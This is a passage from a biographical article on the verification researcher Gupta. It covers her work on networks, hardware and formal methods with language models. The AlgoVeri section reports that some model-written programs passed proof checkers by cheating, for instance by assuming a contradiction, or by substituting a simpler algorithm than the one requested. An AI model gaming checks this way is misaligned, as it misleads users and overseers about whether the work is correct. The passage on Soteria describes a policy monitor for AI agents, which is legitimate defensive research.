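Timepiece was also fast on a real configuration, the more than 100,000 lines published by Internet2, a wide-area network. Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues checked that routes with a tag they guessed meant "do not share" never reach any of Internet2's 253 outside neighbours. This took 38.3 seconds on a laptop, while checking the single formula did not finish in two hours. They simplified some of the routing rules in ways that could cause false alarms but not missed errors.

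The interfaces in these tests took between 3 and 21 lines of code, because routers with the same role could share one. A fat tree has only five roles, based on a router's distance from the destination. However, the tool's developers wrote these interfaces themselves, and operators of less regular networks may find them harder to write.

Timepiece appeared at PLDI 2023, a leading conference on programming languages. Gupta also received a distinguished paper award there for *Synthesizing MILP Constraints for Efficient and Robust Optimization*, which she wrote with Jingbo Wang and Chao Wang, a former member of her NEC department. Optimisation software often accepts only linear constraints. Their method generates these from conditions that combine "and", "or" and "not", and proves the result correct.

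Gupta described the state of the network research in a keynote in Bengaluru in October 2025. According to the abstract from ATVA (2025), a conference on automated verification, the user still annotates each router with an interface, and the tool checks that the interfaces are inductive and correct. The talk also covered newer work that analyzes the performance of a single network switch using a simplified description of the packets queuing at its inputs. Gupta reported speed-ups of orders of magnitude for both methods. She did the work with Walker, Maria Apostolaki, Dexin Zhang and Divya Raghunathan, all then at Princeton.

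Generating the interfaces automatically would spare users much of the work. According to Princeton University's *NeTS*, this is one goal of a National Science Foundation grant that Gupta and Walker lead. Timepiece's developers usually began with the property itself as the interface and strengthened it whenever the solver found a counterexample, and a program might be able to follow the same routine.

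### Hardware blocks as sets of instructions

Gupta also went back to hardware, working with Sharad Malik of Princeton's electrical and computer engineering department and with the computer scientist Margaret Martonosi. Her work with Malik starts from a difference between processors and accelerators, which are parts of a chip built for one job, such as encryption or running neural networks. A processor has an instruction set that specifies how each instruction changes the registers and memory, but an accelerator usually has no such description. Software controls it by writing values to certain addresses, and the precise effects may appear only in an informal manual and in the circuit design.

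An instruction-level abstraction (ILA) treats each of these commands as an instruction. Imagine a block that adds up numbers. Its ILA has one piece of state, a 32-bit total, and three instructions:

- a write to address 0 sets the total to zero;
- a write to address 1 adds the written value to the total;
- a read from address 2 returns the total and leaves it unchanged.

The circuit may take several clock cycles to do an addition and have many registers that software cannot access. To check it against the ILA, an engineer states which register holds the total and when each instruction has finished. A solver then looks for a case in which the ILA and the circuit start with equal totals, carry out the same instruction and end with different totals or return different values. If the designer gave the circuit only a 16-bit register for the total, the solver can start from 65,535 and add 1, which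 makes the ILA's total 65,536 and the circuit's 0.

If no instruction can produce a difference, induction extends the result to every sequence of instructions, provided that both start in matching states. The engineer again needs invariants to rule out states that the circuit can never reach, or the solver will report false alarms, as Varvel did. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2020 paper by Hongce Zhang, Weikun Yang, Grigory Fedyukovich, Gupta and Malik on generating such invariants automatically.

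Engineers also have to write the ILA, and most existing designs come without one. In 2021 and 2022, Yu Zeng, Gupta, Malik and others published work on deriving these models from the circuit design. One of the papers covers the first step, identifying which of a circuit's registers belong to the state that software can see.

Princeton University lists several awards for Gupta's hardware research. She won a best paper award in 2021 at Design, Automation and Test in Europe (DATE), a major chip design conference. The winning paper was almost certainly *Leveraging Processor Modeling and Verification for General Hardware Modules*, by Yue Xing, Huaixi Lu, Gupta and Malik, because it is her only paper that DBLP lists for that year's conference. She also won the 2020 best paper award from *ACM Transactions on Design Automation of Electronic Systems*. One of her papers, presented at the MICRO-51 conference,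 received an honourable mention in *IEEE Micro*'s Top Picks for 2018, and another was nominated for best paper at DATE in 2026.

### Students, teaching and service

Three of Gupta's doctoral students had graduated by early 2025. Lauren Pick, who finished in 2021, worked on proving that programs do not leak secret information and is now an assistant professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Alberdingk Thijm finished in 2024 with a thesis on modular control plane verification and went to Apple. Raghunathan finished in 2025 and joined Amazon Web Services. Gupta's current group has five graduate students, among them Dexin Zhang, who worked on the research presented in the Bengaluru keynote.

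She has taught Princeton's introductory course on programming systems four times, beginning in her first semester, and a graduate course on automated reasoning about software most years since 2015. She told Hulette that some of the sophomores from the first course went on to take the second. She was also pleased to see many women in the graduate class and wanted more of them to stay in research. She later helped write the department's plan for bringing under-represented groups into computing. Her departmental profile lists her as director of graduate studies for admissions, and her page at Princeton's engineering school links to an announcement of faculty "commended for outstanding teaching".

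Gupta has served on the steering committee of the Computer Aided Verification conference since 2013. She gave a keynote at the main conference on SAT solving in 2020. In 2022 she gave one on SMT-based verification of control planes at the Federated Logic Conference, a joint meeting of several logic and verification conferences. She also spoke there at a day in honour of Randal Bryant, whose decision diagrams she had used in her thesis. The Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi gave her its Distinguished Alumni Award in 2023.

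## Formal methods and machine learning: recent work and public statements

In November 2026, Gupta's home page listed a project called "Formal Methods with and for AI and Machine Learning". Her collaborators on it are Chi Jin and Sharad Malik at Princeton, Osbert Bastani at the University of Pennsylvania and Xujie Si at the University of Toronto.

The work goes in two directions. In one, a language model proposes a program, an invariant or a proof, and a checker accepts or rejects it. The model can be unreliable, because nothing counts as proved until the checker accepts it. In the other, researchers use formal methods to check a system that contains a learned part, or the hardware that runs it.

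### A language model inside a model checker

Gupta's home page also lists a best-paper runner-up award from a workshop on AI for verifiable coding at NeurIPS 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The award was most likely for *Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2026), by Yu-Wei Fan, SooHyuk Cho, Gupta and Malik. The workshop schedule in NeurIPS's *AI for Verifiable Coding* (2026) lists these four together.

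IC3 is a leading algorithm for proving that a circuit never enters a bad state. It builds an invariant out of smaller facts called lemmas. Starting from a bad state, it uses a solver to find states that could come just before it, and tries to prove that the circuit can't reach them. Ruling out states one at a time would take far too long, so it looks for lemmas that exclude many at once. Most IC3 tools choose these lemmas by fixed rules, often working on individual bits.

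Fan and colleagues give an example with two copies of a controller. Both receive the same input a, and their other inputs, b, must also be equal unless a is 0. Each copy loads a counter with b (or with 0 if a is 0), counts down and signals when it finishes. The goal is to prove that both always finish together, which would mean that differences in b never affect the timing.

Working backwards, IC3 has to rule out a state in which copy 1 is done and copy 2 is still counting. Pono, a model checker that Gupta and others presented in 2021, picks a lemma that amounts to "copy 1 is not done". This is true one step after the start but false later, so it can't be part of the final invariant. The language model uses the circuit's source code to propose "both copies are in the same phase", which always holds.

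Agentic-IC3 finds such lemmas as follows.

1. The solver collects up to five of the states it has to rule out.
2. The language model reads them alongside the design and the lemmas proved so far, and proposes up to five new lemmas.
3. A bounded model check looks for a real run that violates a proposed lemma. If it finds one, the model gets the run and revises the lemma.
4. IC3 tries to prove the remaining lemmas. It adds a lemma only if a solver confirms that it holds at the start and that, given the earlier lemmas, the next step preserves it.

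The model can also request the values of a new quantity, such as the sum of two counters, which may stay constant while each counter changes. If a lemma turns out to be a poor choice, the model can go back and replace it.

Fan and colleagues tested the method on 14 hardware problems with a limit of one hour each, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Agentic-IC3 solved 10. The conventional tool rIC3 solved five, as did A-IC3, which uses machine learning to choose among fixed strategies. Pono solved none. Agentic-IC3 was the only tool to solve four of the problems, including an arbitration circuit that it verified in 55 seconds. It was slower on an easy multiplier problem, taking 21 seconds while rIC3 and A-IC3 took about three. All four of its failures were on processors. In one, the model repeatedly mixed up values from different instructions.

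These results probably overstate the method's advantage. Fan and colleagues mainly chose problems that are hard for conventional IC3 tools, so the gap would likely be smaller on ordinary designs. Each tool also had a single processor core, but the language model ran on OpenAI's hardware, and waiting for its answers took 87% of the total time on the solved problems.

Sending the model several states at once, letting it define new quantities and letting it backtrack all helped, but removing any one of these reduced the number of solved problems by at most one. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from having a language model read the design. In 2021 Gupta, Malik and Hongce Zhang had published another method of generating lemmas for hardware model checking, which searched among the formulas that a grammar allows.

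### Proving programs correct in small pieces

In *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues, including Gupta and Jin, apply language models to software. The model receives a program and its specification and must write a proof that the program meets the specification. The proof is written in Lean, a language whose small core program checks every step. One task involves a function that takes a list in which one number appears once and all the others twice, and returns the number that appears once. For the list 4, 7, 4, it should return 7.

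Language models often fail when they try to write such a proof in one go, so Goedel-Code-Prover first splits the theorem into lemmas.

1. The model proposes lemmas, together with a proof that they imply the theorem. Lean checks this proof.
2. A program tests each lemma on random inputs. If it finds a counterexample, it discards the whole split. Without this test, the model could propose a false lemma that makes the theorem easy to prove but can never itself be proved.
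3. A split that passes both checks gets a score, which is higher when the lemmas are simpler than the theorem.
4. The model goes on splitting the most complex remaining goal until it reaches a limit. It then tries to prove all the remaining lemmas, using Lean's error messages to correct its attempts.

For a theorem G, the score of a valid split is

$$S = \max\left(1 - \frac{\bar{d}}{d(G)},\ 0\right)$$

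where d(G) is the number of operators in the theorem, such as "and", "equals" or an operation on a list. The number $\bar{d}$ is a smoothed version of the operator count of the largest lemma. In the example, the theorem has 18 operators, and the model might split it into lemmas with 7 and 8. The score is then at most 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56. Li and colleagues also used this score as a reward in training, so the model learned to propose splits that would rank well.

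They tested it on 427 tasks from three benchmarks: Verina, Clever and *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Gupta also co-wrote. Goedel-Code-Prover, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), proved 62.0% of the tasks. The best of the other specialised provers had 32 billion parameters and proved 23.8%. Li and colleagues point out that the systems used different amounts of computation. Theirs could revise its work over many rounds, while most of the others made 128 independent attempts.

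Splitting also helped GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that they had not trained for this work. The model proved 20.1% of the Verina tasks when it wrote whole proofs and 44.9% with the new search. Reinforcement learning, the final stage of training, added only 1 to 3 percentage points to Goedel-Code-Prover's score.

Other systems have scored higher than Goedel-Code-Prover. It scored 68.8% on Verina, while Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 result of 96.8% by the company Harmonic. On Clever it scored 54.0%, while *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reports 87.5% for Anthropic's Claude Code. The test set-ups differed, but gaps this large suggest that Goedel-Code-Prover is best seen as a strong small model. The field was also changing fast. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, from the developers of F*, another proof language, says that agents able to write very large bodies of proof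 arrived in late 2025.

### Checking agents and accelerators

*Soteria* (2026), by Mike He, Ankush Desai, Malik and Gupta, belongs to the second direction. It checks the plans of AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a payment system or an email account. Mike He, one of Gupta's doctoral students, lists it as an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2026.

Soteria can handle rules about the order of events, the relations between values and where data may go. For example, a shop that uses an agent for refunds might require it to confirm a customer's identity before paying, to refund no more than the customer paid, and never to put a card number in an email.

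The language model writes its plan as a set of steps, each with a condition that must hold before the agent takes it. A solver checks the plan against the policy before the agent uses any tool. The plan fails if it allows a payment before the identity check. Once the agent starts work, a monitor blocks any action that would break the policy, and the plan helps the agent recover.

The proof depends on an accurate description of each tool. If the payment tool can report success without sending the money, but its description omits this, the proof does not cover what happens next. The solver may also fail to reach an answer, and planning uses extra tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. He and his co-authors suggest reusing plans for similar tasks to save tokens.

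Gupta has also worked on validating accelerators, some of which run neural networks. DBLP lists *Application-level Validation of Accelerator Designs Using a Formal Software/Hardware Interface* (2024), which she wrote with Malik, He and ten others. In 2023, Gupta, Malik and two colleagues had proposed instruction-level abstractions as a formal software/hardware interface.

Validating a design on whole applications can reveal problems that tests of single operations miss. For example, an accelerator might round each multiplication so slightly that it still passes its own test, but the errors could add up over the many layers of a neural network and change the final answer.

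Gupta has published very little on verifying neural networks themselves. DBLP lists only two titles on the subject from 2020 to 2024, both from 2020. One is about designing binarized networks, whose weights take only two values, to be easier for SAT solvers to handle. The other is about verifying recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, by working out which states they can reach. Her 2026 papers on language models are about checking the models' lemmas, proofs and plans, and prove nothing about the models themselves.

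### When the specification is wrong

These proofs establish only what their specifications state. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same elements as the input.

Zhao and colleagues measured a related problem with AlgoVeri, a set of 77 textbook algorithms. They wrote matching specifications for each algorithm in three verification languages, Lean, Dafny and Verus. A language model had to write the program and its proof, with several rounds to correct errors. They then used a second language model to judge whether each program that passed the checker used the requested algorithm.

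| Language | Gemini 3 Flash: passed the checker | Also passed the judge | GPT-5.3 Codex: passed the checker | Also passed the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 55.8% | 40.3% | 49.4% | 42.9% |
| Verus | 26.0% | 24.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Lean | 9.1% | 7.8% | 23.4% | 11.7% |

In Dafny, 12 of the 43 programs by Gemini 3 Flash that passed the checker failed the second test, as did 9 of the 18 by GPT-5.3 Codex in Lean. Some programs passed the checker by cheating, for instance by assuming a contradiction, from which anything follows. Others used a simpler algorithm than the one requested. One such program tracked which items belonged to the same group but left out the step that makes later look-ups fast. Its answers could still be correct, and the specification did not cover speed. The judge can make mistakes, so these counts are approximate.

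The scores are already dated, since they come from models available in early 2026. They also depend heavily on the language. An SMT solver does much of the proving in Dafny, whereas in Lean the models have to write out the proof, and they often cited lemmas that didn't exist.

Zhao and colleagues had experts write and review the specifications to avoid errors. For a sample of hard tasks, they also proved that removing any clause would allow unwanted behaviour. Testing alone had not prevented errors in Verina, where Harmonic reported them in 10% of the specifications.

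Goedel-Code-Prover's results contain similar evidence. In 47 of the 427 tasks, random testing found an input for which the program violated its specification, so no proof was possible. Either the program or the specification could have been at fault. Twenty-four of these tasks came from Clever and AlgoVeri, whose programs GPT-5.2 had written and the researchers had checked by hand.

Li and colleagues start from finished specifications and leave the translation of informal requirements to future work. In Soteria, a language model drafts the specifications and people check them. This check is important because the solver will enforce a rule even if it is wrong. Zhao and colleagues warn against relying too much on automated proof and argue that people should spend less time checking code and more time checking whether specifications are valid and complete.

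### Courses and public remarks

Gupta also teaches the subject. In spring 2026 she taught a graduate course called "Formal methods with and for Machine Learning". Her fall 2026 seminar for independent student projects is called "Auto-generation of Programs, Specifications, and Proofs", while the 2025 title ended in "Tests" instead of "Proofs".

Gupta was already speaking publicly about safety in 2017, when she told Hulette that computer failures could be minor, like a frozen computer, or large-scale, like the breakdown of an airline's systems, and were "sometimes lethal, as we saw recently in accidents with self-driving cars". She called testing useful but incomplete, and described the more ambitious goal of showing that a system always works as intended, or finding every deviation before anyone deploys it.

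When Schultz asked in 2021 what she would say to a young person considering a career in engineering or computing research, Gupta recommended learning about the social and ethical dimensions of the work as well as the technical side. She said that engineers are drawn to building new things, but that with technology moving so fast there was "a tremendous need for doing so responsibly and ethically at all levels". Her home page lists invited talks up to October 2025, and none has AI safety or governance in its title.
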